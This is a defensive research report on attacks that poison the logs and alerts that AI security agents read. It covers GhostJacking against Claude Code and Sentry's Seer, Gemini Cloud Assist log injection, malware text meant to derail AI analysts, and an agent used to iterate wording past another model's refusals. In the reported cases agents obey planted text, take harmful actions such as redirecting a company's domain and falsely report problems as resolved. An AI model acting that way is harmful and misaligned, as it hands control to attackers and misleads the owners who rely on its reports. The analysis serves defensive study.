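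SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack on AI agents that review firewall logs. The attacker sends a malicious request to a company's website, and Cloudflare's firewall blocks it and logs it word for word. Later, an analyst asks an AI agent to review what the firewall has blocked. The agent treats the attacker's text as guidance, changes the company's DNS settings so that its domain points to the attacker, and reports the problem as resolved. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the text imitated the output of a security scanner, so the harmful change looked like a fix for a problem the scanner had found.

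The firewall worked correctly throughout, and its log entry for the block carried the text to the agent. The result is worse than an ordinary outage because the company loses its website and email, and the attacker can also receive messages meant for its staff, including password reset links. The DNS records can be corrected quickly, but other networks store DNS answers for a while and may keep sending traffic to the attacker.

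An analyst had to request the review, so the agent was not a fully automated defender. SecurityWeek and SC Media do not report whether the agent then asked permission to change the records. If it did, someone in the test approved the change.

#### What the attack required

For Tenet's attack to work, the firewall had to record the attacker's words, and one agent had to be able to both read the log and edit DNS records. SC Media reports that the demonstration used two separate connections, one for reading and one for making changes. Someone also had to ask for a review while the planted entry was among those the agent would read.

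Tenet says the attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the configuration Cloudflare recommends. SC Media adds that Claude Code was running the Sonnet 4.6 model. If the figure comes from ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The figure also measures only whether the agent followed the text once the researchers had set up everything else.

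The chance of success against a company picked at random would be much lower. If a quarter of companies give one agent both permissions, and somebody at half of those asks for a review at the right time, an attack that fools the agent 90% of the time would succeed against about 11% of companies (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.9). An attacker could improve the timing by sending a new request every day, but could not give the agent permissions it lacks.

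The security vendor PointGuard AI likewise stresses in *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

#### One agent attacks another

Tenet's result of nine in ten is surprising because Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word in Shah's LogJack tests. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the tools and the action the attacker wanted. One likely reason for the gap is that LogJack used a fixed set of texts, while Tenet could adapt its text to the target.

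Tenet says it used one AI agent to devise an attack on another. The target's refusals revealed what wording it would accept, and the attacking agent kept trying until the target complied. The two ran in separate sessions with memory switched off, so neither knew about the other.

This is a form of probing in which a refusal gives the attacker useful information, as an overly detailed error message would. An outsider normally can't read the replies of a company's internal agent, but can practise on another copy of the same commercial product. The vendor might notice the repeated attempts, as it might with antivirus scanners that send files away for a verdict.

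### Fake alerts and a trusted intermediary

The other two versions of GhostJacking used services that accept error reports from outside, and didn't need a firewall. In both, the agent ran the attacker's code.

Datadog, a monitoring service, gives customers keys to put in their web pages so that visitors' browsers can report faults. Anyone can copy these keys. Tenet used one to create a fake urgent alert containing a command. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent ran the command, which exposed cloud credentials in the laboratory.

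Sentry, which collects error reports from applications, also relies on public identifiers. Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read Tenet's fake report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion. A coding agent acted on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. Antipov (2026) points out in *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* that the coding agent never received the original planted text.

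The Sentry result matters for designs that split the work between a cautious agent that reads and a powerful one that acts. A sanitiser in front of the second agent would remove outsiders' words from the logs, but Seer had already rewritten those words as advice. The split protects the owner only if the second agent needs something besides the first agent's advice before it can act. In He and Yu's design for agent-native telemetry, for example, an agent's conclusions alone can't authorise an automatic repair.

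Tenet had demonstrated a simpler attack through Sentry two months earlier and called it Agentjacking. Hackread's *Agentjacking* explains that when a developer asked a coding agent to investigate a fake report, the agent could follow the attacker's instructions. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore it. This suggests that a warning in the agent's instructions is weak protection against a convincing report.

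### How many organisations are exposed?

Press reports gave several very different figures for GhostJacking, partly because they counted different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least 48 organisations, including six in the Fortune 500 | Organisations that Tenet found using a potentially susceptible Cloudflare configuration |
| More than 15,000 organisations | Tenet's extrapolation from 73 public items connected with 48 companies |
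| More than 2,700 | Datadog keys that Tenet found exposed online |
| Nearly 2,400 | Sentry identifiers that Tenet found exposed online |
| 42% and 48% of the Fortune 500 | The shares of these large US companies that use Cloudflare and Datadog |

The 48 organisations are the best evidence of exposure in the Cloudflare case, but they are only potentially susceptible. The extrapolation multiplies that number by more than 300, and would be accurate only if companies that leave public traces of their configuration were typical of the rest. Antipov notes that it estimates possible configurations rather than confirmed break-ins.

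An exposed key lets a stranger write an alert, but it does not show that the company has an agent that will read the alert and act on it. Antipov gives 2,700 as the number of organisations with the vulnerable Cloudflare configuration, but SC Media and SecurityWeek both report the figure as a count of Datadog keys, which is more likely to be right.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the most dramatic claim, that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The only figures in the article close to half are the shares of companies that use Cloudflare and Datadog. A customer of either is vulnerable only if it also gives an agent access to the logs and enough authority to do harm.

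### The vendors' responses and Tenet's advice

Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June 2026. At the conference, its researchers said that everything fixable had been fixed, but that the shared pattern was "a design reality" the platforms acknowledged they could not eliminate. This is Tenet's summary of the vendors' position, and it is plausible because a firewall log has to contain what the attacker sent, and an error tracker has to accept reports from software running on strangers' computers.

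Sentry's response to the earlier attack is the best documented. Callahan (2026) reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June and that Sentry had introduced a filter for one particular string by 12 June. Sentry declined to change the platform, calling such a fix "technically not defensible". Callahan's outlet appears to use AI reporters, so the quoted wording may not be exact. The filter stops an attacker who copies the demonstration, but a new wording would get past it.

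Anthropic fixed a separate flaw that Tenet found in the desktop version of Claude. The application limited which outside servers it could contact, but a gateway accepted a permit that the attacker had obtained from a different environment and hidden in a document. The attacker could then use Claude to send out private data. This part of the problem had an exact solution because ordinary code can check whether a permit belongs to the environment where it is used.

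Tenet also released agent-jackstop, a free tool for the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. It blocks outgoing connections by default, requires a person to approve commands, keeps the agent's commands from reading stored credentials, and tells the agent not to trust the output of its tools. Blocking connections should stop most of the harm in the Datadog and Sentry attacks, where the agent had to download the attacker's software. It would do much less in the Cloudflare attack, because an agent that manages DNS records must be able to reach Cloudflare, and the attacker needs no other connection.

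IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends a more direct protection: giving agents that read logs no power to change anything. It also recommends requiring human approval for changes to DNS, certificates and other settings that could redirect traffic. Either rule would have interrupted the Cloudflare attack, though an approver who saw only a request to apply a scanner's recommended repair might have agreed to it. The constrained-action prototype would also have interrupted the attack, because editing DNS records was not on its fixed list of actions.

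Jeff Brown, a practitioner IANS consulted, worries most about working out afterwards who did what. When an agent makes a change using an employee's credentials, the record appears to show that the employee made it. IANS therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity and logging its actions separately. This would make the cause of an attack easier to trace, though it wouldn't prevent one.

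Tenet has a commercial interest in how organisations respond. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that in June Tenet launched a product that simulates an agent's likely next moves and intervenes if they look dangerous. At DEF CON, the researchers said that the "real fix" was to monitor an agent as it runs and stop it before it acts, which is close to a description of that product. This isn't a reason to doubt that the attacks worked or that they show a problem, but a buyer would need separate tests to know whether Tenet's product solves it better than removing the agent's write access, which costs nothing.

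### Google's cloud assistant

More than a year earlier, log text had already misled Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps Google Cloud customers understand their systems, partly by summarising log entries. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an outsider could plant instructions in those entries. Tenable is a security company, and it too sells protection for cloud systems.

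Tenable's *The Trifecta* gives a fuller account of the test. The researchers set up a mock victim's service and sent it a request containing planted text. The text imitated the end of a log entry, so Gemini did not treat what followed as logged data. The forged structure that spoiled most of the summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment used the same idea. When the mock victim asked Gemini to explain the entry, its summary included a link to a fraudulent page.

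The attacker didn't need an account with the victim, only a service that the public could reach. An ordinary question from the victim, such as why some requests were failing, could lead the assistant to read the planted entry. The screen hid most of the text unless the user expanded it.

The link could trick an employee into giving away a password. Tenable argued that an attacker could go further, for example by telling Gemini to look up weaknesses in the company's access settings and put them into a link. This was a reasonable concern because Gemini had permission to look up a customer's cloud resources, but Tenable said only that this should be possible and did not report doing it. Gemini did not change or disconnect anything in the test, and the attack still depended on a person following the link.

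Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later and said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Web addresses in log summaries now appear as plain text instead of clickable links.

This fix is broader than Sentry's filter because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction. But removing the link doesn't stop planted text from changing the rest of the summary, so an attacker might still get the assistant to leave out an attack or blame the wrong machine. A user could also copy the address by hand, although showing it as plain text makes the deception easier to spot.

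### Probing a firewall with AI

GhostJacking and the Gemini attack both involve forged input. Cloudflare has demonstrated probing against its own web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes an automated tester that changed each request according to whether the firewall had blocked or passed the previous ones. The tester covered six categories of attack and found gaps that Cloudflare considered worth fixing.

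This is the same basic loop as Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, applied to a current commercial product. Cloudflare chose it because adapting to each response can uncover variations that a fixed set of tests would miss. AI models probably help most by saving expert labor, since a model can propose the next variation without an expert first working out the firewall's rules.

Cloudflare was looking for ways to evade the firewall, not for harmless activity that triggers a block. The demonstration is good evidence that adaptive probing can find weaknesses in a real firewall. But because the tester ran with permission in a staging environment, the results can't be used to estimate how many requests an outsider could send before someone noticed.

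Cloudflare also uses language models for defence. A later post (Cloudflare, 2026) describes a managed service in which several AI agents analyse security alerts and make recommendations to human analysts. Conventional software collects the evidence separately from the models' analysis. The company did not present this as a response to GhostJacking, but the design avoids the dangerous combination in Tenet's test as long as the analysts, and not the agents, make the changes. Planted text could still affect the advice analysts receive.

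### Who wrote the input, and what followed

Two product tests described earlier are useful comparisons because they did not involve language models. Marcio Enriquez experimented with Microsoft's Defender, and Wressnegger and colleagues used an email containing a malware signature to make an antivirus product remove a mailbox.

| Demonstration | Who could supply the input | What the product did | A person's part | Remedy |
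|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostJacking, Cloudflare | Anyone who could send the website a request | Redirected the company's domain | Asked for a review | Owner must limit the agent |
| GhostJacking, Datadog | Anyone who found a public key | Ran the attacker's command | Asked for an error check | Owner must limit the agent |
| GhostJacking, Sentry | Anyone who found a public identifier | One agent's advice led another to run code | Asked for help with an error | Filter for one text, after the June attack |
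| Gemini Cloud Assist | Anyone who could reach a public service | Showed a fraudulent link | Asked about the logs and had to follow the link | Links in log summaries no longer clickable |
| Microsoft Defender | Someone controlling accounts inside the network | Disabled 18 accounts | None needed | Customer can exempt accounts and reverse actions |
| Commercial antivirus | Anyone who could send an email | Quarantined or deleted a mailbox | None needed | Researchers proposed exempting some files |

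In all four language-model cases, an outsider could supply the text, but the attack took effect only when an employee asked a question. Organisations that set an agent to review every alert automatically remove that step, which makes the attack easier. Pasquini and colleagues' laboratory agents already worked that way.

The two conventional products did more of what a forger of alerts would want, because they cut the owner off from accounts or data without waiting for anyone's approval. None of the language-model demonstrations led an agent to isolate a healthy machine or disable an innocent user's account. The Cloudflare agent came closest when it took away the company's domain, but it did so by giving the domain to the attacker.

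The remedies also differ in whether they remove the cause. Conventional software can make a mistake much like Gemini's. For example, a program might ban any address it finds in a report of a failed login, including in the username the visitor typed. A visitor could then get someone else banned by typing that person's address as the username. The programmer can remove the cause by taking the address only from the part of the report that the system itself filled in, so that what the visitor types can no longer affect who gets banned.

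Nobody has an equally exact fix for a language model that has to read a visitor's text to do its job, but the owner can still limit what the model can do after it misreads that text. If the agent in Tenet's test had been unable to edit DNS records, it could only have given the analyst bad advice.

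## Incidents and attackers' observed behaviour

GhostJacking was a test. The best-documented real attack with forged input took place in October and November 2024 and did not require AI. Someone sent packets that appeared to come from Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides its users' identities. The packets triggered automatic complaints from other networks, and some of Tor's machines lost their connections as a result.

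Most other real-world evidence is about attackers evading detection. They test their malware against security products, and some now fill it with text meant to mislead AI tools that analyse it. Cases where an attacker clearly wanted a defender to cut off something healthy are harder to find, either because they are rare or because victims don't recognise them.

### Forged scans from Tor's addresses

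Tor passes each user's traffic through several relays, many of them in commercial data centres. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's account, reports that complaints about port scanning began on 20 October. The first complaints were about Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays, and later ones were about the relays. None of these machines had scanned anybody. An attacker was sending connection requests with the machines' addresses forged as the return addresses, and networks that received the requests automatically complained to the data centres.

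Some hosting companies suspended relays or blocked the directory authorities. According to gus, a few relays went offline temporarily, and many operators had to spend time answering complaints. On 7 November, the Tor Project, the security company GreyNoise and other helpers traced the packets to their source and stopped them.

The technical cause, forged source addresses, is well established. delroth (2024), who runs several relays, received a complaint listing 25 refused connections in a little over an hour. delroth searched the server for an hour or two and found no malware. A traffic monitor then showed replies arriving from machines that the server had never contacted, which happens when somebody else sends traffic under its address. Two more of delroth's relays, in other countries and with other providers, were receiving similar replies.

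There is also good evidence that the attacker chose Tor relays deliberately. Enkidu (2024) reports in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* having 11 addresses at one hosting company, three of which ran relays. Only those three drew complaints. If the complaints had fallen on three of the 11 at random, the chance of getting exactly those three would have been 1 in 165.

The attacker's purpose is less certain. A scan with a forged address is useless as a scan, because the replies go to the address's real owner. delroth considered whether somebody had mistyped an address in a scanner's settings, but thought the traffic too light and too prolonged for that. The most likely aim, as gus, delroth and Enkidu all suggest, was to get Tor's addresses blocked. OCCRP, an organisation of investigative journalists, reports in *Unknown Hackers Crashed the Darknet During the US Election*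 (2024) that the attackers boasted on a blog of bringing Tor to a partial halt, though they had a reason to exaggerate the damage. It also reports that some users lost access. gus says that the attack had no effect on users, but the Tor Project had a reason to reassure people.

This was only partly an attack on automated defenders. Software detected the supposed scans and sent the complaints, but the published accounts don't record how often a person at the hosting company decided to suspend a relay. The harm also fell mainly on Tor, so the operators of the networks whose sensors had accepted the forged packets had little reason to fix the problem. Corallo (2024), in *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, quotes a later message from delroth, who had been in contact with the company behind many of the complaints and said it was making no attempt to filter out forged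 addresses.

Checking for a completed handshake would have exposed the forgery, but in delroth's case the firewall refused the connections, so no handshake could take place. To make that check, the complaining network would have needed to answer the requests, perhaps from a decoy server, before accusing anyone.

The method may be older than the Tor campaign. Judy (2024), a network operator, recalls in *abuse of abuse notices* that attackers were using a large hosting company's complaint system in the same way in 2022. Judy also saw posts on hacking forums that offered this as a service, which suggests that somebody thought the attack worth selling. After enough complaints, many internet providers discard all traffic to the accused address. This account is one person's recollection, without packet records, so it is much weaker evidence than the Tor case.

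### Account lockouts

Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anybody who knows a username may be able to lock its owner out. MITRE's *Inducing Account Lockout*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, rates the likelihood of this attack as high, though that rating is a judgement rather than a count of incidents.

Lockouts are common in real incidents, but locking users out is often not the attacker's goal. On 31 May 2026, an attacker began guessing the six-digit codes that customers of the password manager Dashlane need to add a new device. Dashlane's software automatically locked the targeted accounts, which temporarily shut out numerous customers. The attacker guessed the codes for fewer than 20 customers and downloaded their encrypted password vaults (Dashlane, 2026).

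Dashlane says the attacker wanted to register new devices, and the downloads support this, so the lockouts were probably a side effect. Guessing of this kind produces far more lockouts than break-ins. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if an account locks after ten guesses, the attacker would get into about one account in 100,000 and lock nearly all the others.

A deliberate lockout is hard to recognise because someone who only wanted to lock customers out could send the same requests as someone guessing passwords. *The 90-Day Siege*, a report by the security company Guardz on a password-guessing campaign, counted 257,764 lockouts in the United States in the week of 2 March. If one in a thousand had been deliberate, those 258 or so lockouts would not have visibly changed the total.

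The accounts an attacker targets may help an investigator tell password guessing from deliberate disruption. A password guesser usually tries whatever accounts are available, while someone who wants to disrupt a company would do better to lock out its administrators, perhaps just before another attack. An owner who records only weekly lockout totals would miss that pattern.

### Text aimed at AI analysts

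Since 2025, researchers have found text in real malware that seems intended only to influence an AI model. In the documented cases, the text is meant to make the model call the file harmless or stop examining it, not to make a defender isolate a machine or disable an account.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes what may be the first public example, a program called Skynet that someone uploaded anonymously to a malware-scanning site. It contained an instruction to report that there was no malware, which two OpenAI models ignored. The program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess whether its author was testing an idea, making a joke or preparing an attack.

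By June 2026, such text was appearing in working malware. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes a data-stealing program that had infected packages on PyPI, a site where programmers share Python code. The program's file began with a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons, apparently to make an AI model refuse to read further. Zscaler compared several waves of the campaign and found such text only in the latest, so the developers had probably added it recently.

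Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that the trick could work against a poorly designed AI scanner, but that conventional detection would still catch the malware. Report.az's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026) provides some evidence that it does work, reporting that Anthropic's Claude stopped its analysis during the researchers' tests. However, that article relies on another publication's summary, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

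SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines a more elaborate attempt. The malware, which steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers, contains 38 fake system messages, such as notices that the AI analyst has run out of memory or that its session has expired. SentinelLABS does not report testing whether the messages work. It links the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. Static scanners on the malware-scanning site VirusTotal still missed the file when SentinelLABS published its analysis, but probably not because of the fake messages, since such scanners generally look for known patterns and do not follow instructions.

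#### A test based on a real case

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a script that the company found on its platform in March 2026, which contained thousands of lines telling AI reviewers that the code was safe. People were using scripts of this general type to run proxy services on Cloudflare's computers. In an experiment, the company then added similar notices to 100 scripts it already knew were malicious or abusive, and asked seven language models to judge them.

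A few notices reduced one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Large numbers of notices often increased detection, because the models treated the repetition as suspicious. The attacker who wrote thousands of lines may therefore have made the script easier to catch.

Cloudflare also reports that average detection was 67% without any notices, 53% when they made up less than 1% of a file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the notices, because file size also mattered. The same few notices make up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models were much worse at judging large files anyway, catching nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over three megabytes. The result for the single cheaper model is better evidence because it compares the same scripts with and without notices.

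At the highest volumes, some of the more capable models returned garbled text or refused to answer. Software that blocks a script only after a clear verdict would then fail to block it. An owner can avoid this by holding the script for review whenever the model gives no usable answer. Cloudflare also recommends deleting comments before the model reads the code, which is easier than cleaning a security log because comments do not affect what a program does.

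#### Reading intent from planted text

An investigator who sees only a log could easily think that text in it was meant to fool the defender when it had another audience. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found real attack requests labelled as though they were part of a security exercise. It concluded that the labels were partly meant for the attacker's own AI assistant, which might otherwise have refused to help.

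Attackers also plant text outside malware. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* documents examples on live web pages, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

### Testing malware against security products

The evidence for probing is strongest where attackers test their own files. Scan4You let customers check whether antivirus products would detect their malware. It began in 2009, according to Security Affairs' *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service* (2018). Legitimate scanning sites do something similar but share the files with antivirus companies. Scan4You promised not to share them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury convicts cyber criminal operating counter antivirus service*.

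A US jury convicted Scan4You's operator, Ruslans Bondars, in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice announced his sentence in *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Prosecutors said that customers' malware had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, but this does not show how much of the damage depended on testing the malware through the service. The verdict makes Scan4You the best-proven case in this section and establishes that there was a market for privately checking whether defenders would detect malware.

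#### A test that exposed the attacker

Unit 42, the research and response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes investigating an intruder who had bought access to a company's network and was trying to extort money from the company. The team noticed two unfamiliar computers running older versions of Palo Alto Networks' endpoint product, Cortex XDR. The intruder had installed the complete product to test a tool for disabling it.

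The tool did not get past Cortex. Because the test computers were also connected to the victim's network, the investigators could use Cortex to look inside them. They found copies of the tool, videos of it running against several vendors' products, and the name of a person who had probably helped develop it. Unit 42 had moderate confidence in that identification but could not establish whether the same person had carried out the intrusion. Thomas, Cruz and Dinh (2025) later presented the case in a conference talk, *TA Phone Home*.

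The case shows that a private copy of a product may be less private than an attacker expects, unless the test computers stay offline.

#### AI agents as testers

By 2026, at least one attacker had given AI agents much of the work of writing, testing and revising malware. The security company Sophos found that the attacker used Claude Opus agents and the coding tool Cursor. The attacker described the project as a framework for authorised security testing, probably to get around Claude's safeguards. Sophos linked the project to ransomware and data theft.

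ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Leverage AI to Develop Automated Malware Testing Platform* (2026) says the tests covered products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Investigators discovered the project when suspicious files set off alerts on compromised computers. In the Unit 42 case, investigators also learned about the testing because a defender noticed the attacker's files.

The attacker ran the same loop that Cloudflare ran against its own firewall, but without permission. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that the agents let the attacker revise bypass techniques much faster than a human developer could. It also says that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack remains limited. The available findings show that attackers use AI for this work, but not how much it helps them, because they include neither the number of tests nor the share that succeeded.

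Scan4You's customers and the attackers in the other two cases all wanted to avoid detection. The same test results could help someone trigger a block on purpose, but none of these accounts describes anyone doing so.

### Outages with no attacker

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. No attacker was involved, and the software had not mistaken harmless activity for an attack. The outage is relevant only because it shows how much can fail at once when many organisations give the same product deep access to their computers.

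A false accusation can also threaten a service even when nobody has forged anything. The discussion that Judy joined began after ISC, which develops widely used name-server software, received a report that an old text file on its servers was malware. The staff member who received the report said the file was harmless. The worry was that the company managing ISC's domain name might suspend the domain, as had recently happened to another organisation after essentially one complaint. There is no sign that ISC lost its domain.

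### Why there may be so few known cases

The table grades the attacks by how well the published evidence establishes their cause and intent.

| Case | Evidence for the cause | Evidence for the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Tor relays, 2024 | Strong: packet records and a traced source | Strong that Tor was the target; good that the aim was to get it blocked |
| Forged scans in 2022 | Weak: one operator's recollection | Weak |
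| Dashlane lockouts, 2026 | Strong: the company's investigation | Good that the aim was access, not lockout |
| Skynet's planted text | Strong: researchers have the file | Unknown |
| Hades and Gaslight's planted text | Strong: researchers have the files | Strong that the aim was to disrupt AI analysis |
| Scan4You | Proved in court | Proved in court |
| Unit 42's intruder | Strong: investigators reached the test machines | Strong that the aim was evasion |
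| AI-assisted malware testing, 2026 | Good: Sophos's investigation | Good that the aim was evasion |

Only the Tor campaign offers both strong evidence that somebody forged telemetry and good evidence that they did it to get healthy machines cut off. That could be because such attacks are rare or because victims fail to recognise them. delroth had experience investigating hacked servers, yet found the forged packets only after changing what the traffic monitor displayed. A less experienced owner might have reinstalled the server or dismissed the complaint as an ordinary false positive.

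Relay operators could also compare notes on a public mailing list, which showed that many of them had the same problem. A company with one strange block has nobody to compare with, so its staff may lift the block, add the address to an allowlist and close the case without asking who sent the packets.

Corallo automatically discards complaints from networks that never answer questions, and Judy does the same with everything from one hosting company. This saves time but would also hide a new campaign. A flood of forged complaints could therefore make later warnings about real attacks less likely to reach anyone.

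Probing is hard to notice even in a network that records everything. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoy servers to look for AI agents among ordinary attackers. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 attempts, roughly 90,000 a day, and identified eight possible AI agents. Those figures are from early 2025, and attackers use AI far more now. But among that many ordinary attacks, ten probes to find a blocking threshold could easily pass unnoticed.

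The cases that become public are not a fair sample. Unit 42 and Sophos learned of the testing because the attackers made mistakes, and more careful attackers may have left nothing to find. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish attacks their products survived, while a company whose automated defender caused an outage has little reason to disclose it.

Suppose that each victim of a forged alert has a 2% chance of recognising the attack and reporting it publicly. The chance of no public reports is then about 13% with 100 victims and practically zero with 1,000. But if each victim's chance is only 0.1%, there is a 37% chance of no reports from 1,000 victims. A small number of public reports is therefore little guide to how common the attacks are without an estimate of how often victims recognise them.

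AI companies may be able to supply some of the missing evidence, since they can see what attackers ask their models to do. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified 13,873 actions. Such records could show an attacker testing how a defender reacts, although Anthropic's cover only people who used its models and got caught.

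### Easier ways to do harm

Attackers may also have little need for forged alerts. An intruder who controls a computer can often switch off its protection directly. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists many groups and programs that have done this, including the ransomware group Akira. Disabling protection usually suits someone who wants to steal data quietly better than provoking a containment action that might alert staff. An attacker who wants money can encrypt the victim's files, causing an outage that the victim can't end by lifting a block.

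Stolen passwords give attackers another way in, and someone who can log in as a legitimate user has less reason to learn a firewall's thresholds. Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarises a Google report on an intruder who broke into a cloud system in spring 2026. Using an AI coding chatbot, the intruder built and ran a large-scale campaign to collect passwords and other credentials in less than six hours.

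Forged input makes more sense for an attacker who has no access to the target and wants to disrupt it with little effort. The Tor attacker needed only a network that allowed forged return addresses, and did not have to break into a relay or overwhelm one with traffic. This was enough because other people's software sent the complaints and the hosting companies could disconnect the relays.

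## Expert interviews, surveys and official guidance

The harm a forged alert can do depends on how much authority the defender has. Interviews, surveys and official guidance show how much authority organisations grant and what specialists believe and advise, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed. A security manager may worry about forged alerts without ever having received one, or may be unworried after mistaking several for ordinary false positives.

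### The Turing and CSET study

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 23 experts, conducted for CSET and the Alan Turing Institute between November 2022 and January 2023. The experts came from government, industry, universities, defence research and international law in the UK, the US and Australia. The researchers chose them for their direct experience of the subject, so their opinions are informed but the sample is not representative.

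The study found that nobody had yet put an autonomous cyber defence system into operational use. Ordinary routers were already blocking addresses by themselves, but the study concerned software that chooses for itself among many kinds of action across a whole network. It concentrated on reinforcement learning, and Rice and colleagues still knew of no such defender in production in November 2026.

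Lohn and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can manipulate an agent's inputs so that it makes a wrong decision of their choosing. They base the warning on earlier research into AI systems in general and did not test it on a network defender.

The study also describes a trade-off over where to run the agent. If it runs on the routers and computers it defends, an intruder can probably steal a copy and probe it offline. An agent in a separate data centre is easier to protect, but an attacker may be able to interfere with the messages between it and the network. Encryption can keep an attacker from altering those messages but not from blocking them, so the owner must decide what the network should do when it loses contact with the agent.

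Size affects the choice too, because an agent that runs on a router must not use up the router's computing power. The agents of 2023 were small enough that this was hardly a constraint. The winner of the second CAGE competition used neural networks with about 21,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) in total, compared with 159 million for an agent that had beaten experts at the video game Dota 2. Language models are larger still, so most owners will probably run them remotely.

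Lohn and colleagues noted that an attacker might deceive an agent in a way that would never fool a person, leaving it unclear who was legally at fault. They did not think this needed immediate regulation, since existing security products raise similar questions. Before signing a contract, a buyer can still ask who would pay for an outage caused by a forged alert.

### Levels of autonomy

An agent that waits for approval at every step loses its speed advantage, but some actions, such as permanently wiping a computer, are high-risk. Lohn and colleagues therefore suggest a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars. The right level for each action would depend on its complexity and how much harm a mistake would do. An organisation might also change the levels as the threat changes. At every level, staff should be able to redirect or stop the agent, and the agent should record what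 it did and why.

Forged input complicates this proposal because the attacker chooses the target. A scale based on the typical harm from each action would probably let the defender block any address, even an important one, without approval. A safer scale would set the level for each combination of action and target, so that the defender could block an unknown address on its own but would need approval to block a name server.

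### How much autonomy organisations grant

The most useful figures come from four recent surveys. The SANS Institute published two, *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) and *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026). The third is Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The fourth is by Prophet Security, and Kohgadai (2026) summarises it in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*. Darktrace and Prophet Security both sell AI for security teams, and Bromiley also works for Prophet Security.

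| Survey | Sponsor and sample | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon, December 2025 | Rapid7; about 300 people | 13% had fully automated response and 66% had partly automated it |
| Darktrace, 2026 | Darktrace; more than 1,500 people | 14% let AI take some actions independently and 70% only with approval |
| Bromiley, July 2026 | Backslash; 536 people | 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous |
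| Kohgadai, August 2026 | Prophet Security; 250 people | 30% let AI take low-risk actions by itself, another 13% also medium-risk ones, and none gave it full autonomy |

The sample size for Lemon's survey is an estimate, based on 51 respondents making up 17% of the total. The figure for Darktrace comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

Kohgadai's percentages probably describe only the 40% of respondents who already use AI in their SOC. If so, about 17% of the whole sample let AI act without approval (43% of 40%), which is close to Darktrace's 14%. Lemon's 13% is similar but covers all kinds of automation, most of which follows prepared scripts. The 13% may also underestimate unapproved action, because a company with partly automated response might still let its software isolate laptops without approval.

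These results do not show which assets the software may act on. Kohgadai sorts actions by risk, but one company may regard isolating any machine as low-risk while another makes an exception for servers. We therefore can't learn from the surveys how many organisations let the software isolate a vital server or disable an administrator's account, the permissions that would be most useful to someone forging alerts.

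The answers also depend on who responds. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said their AI could act independently, but only 9% of threat analysts did. Darktrace suggests executives overestimate how advanced their defences are. However, the executives and analysts may have worked for different organisations, and some analysts may not know everything their software is allowed to do.

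Estimates of how many security teams use AI at all vary even more. The share is 78% in Bromiley's survey, where every respondent's organisation was using AI or planning to, and 40% in Kohgadai's. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) gives 25%, from research by the security company Flashpoint. Some surveys also count AI that only investigates, and an investigation that ends in a recommendation does not cut anything off. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents to a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI used AI for autonomous investigations.

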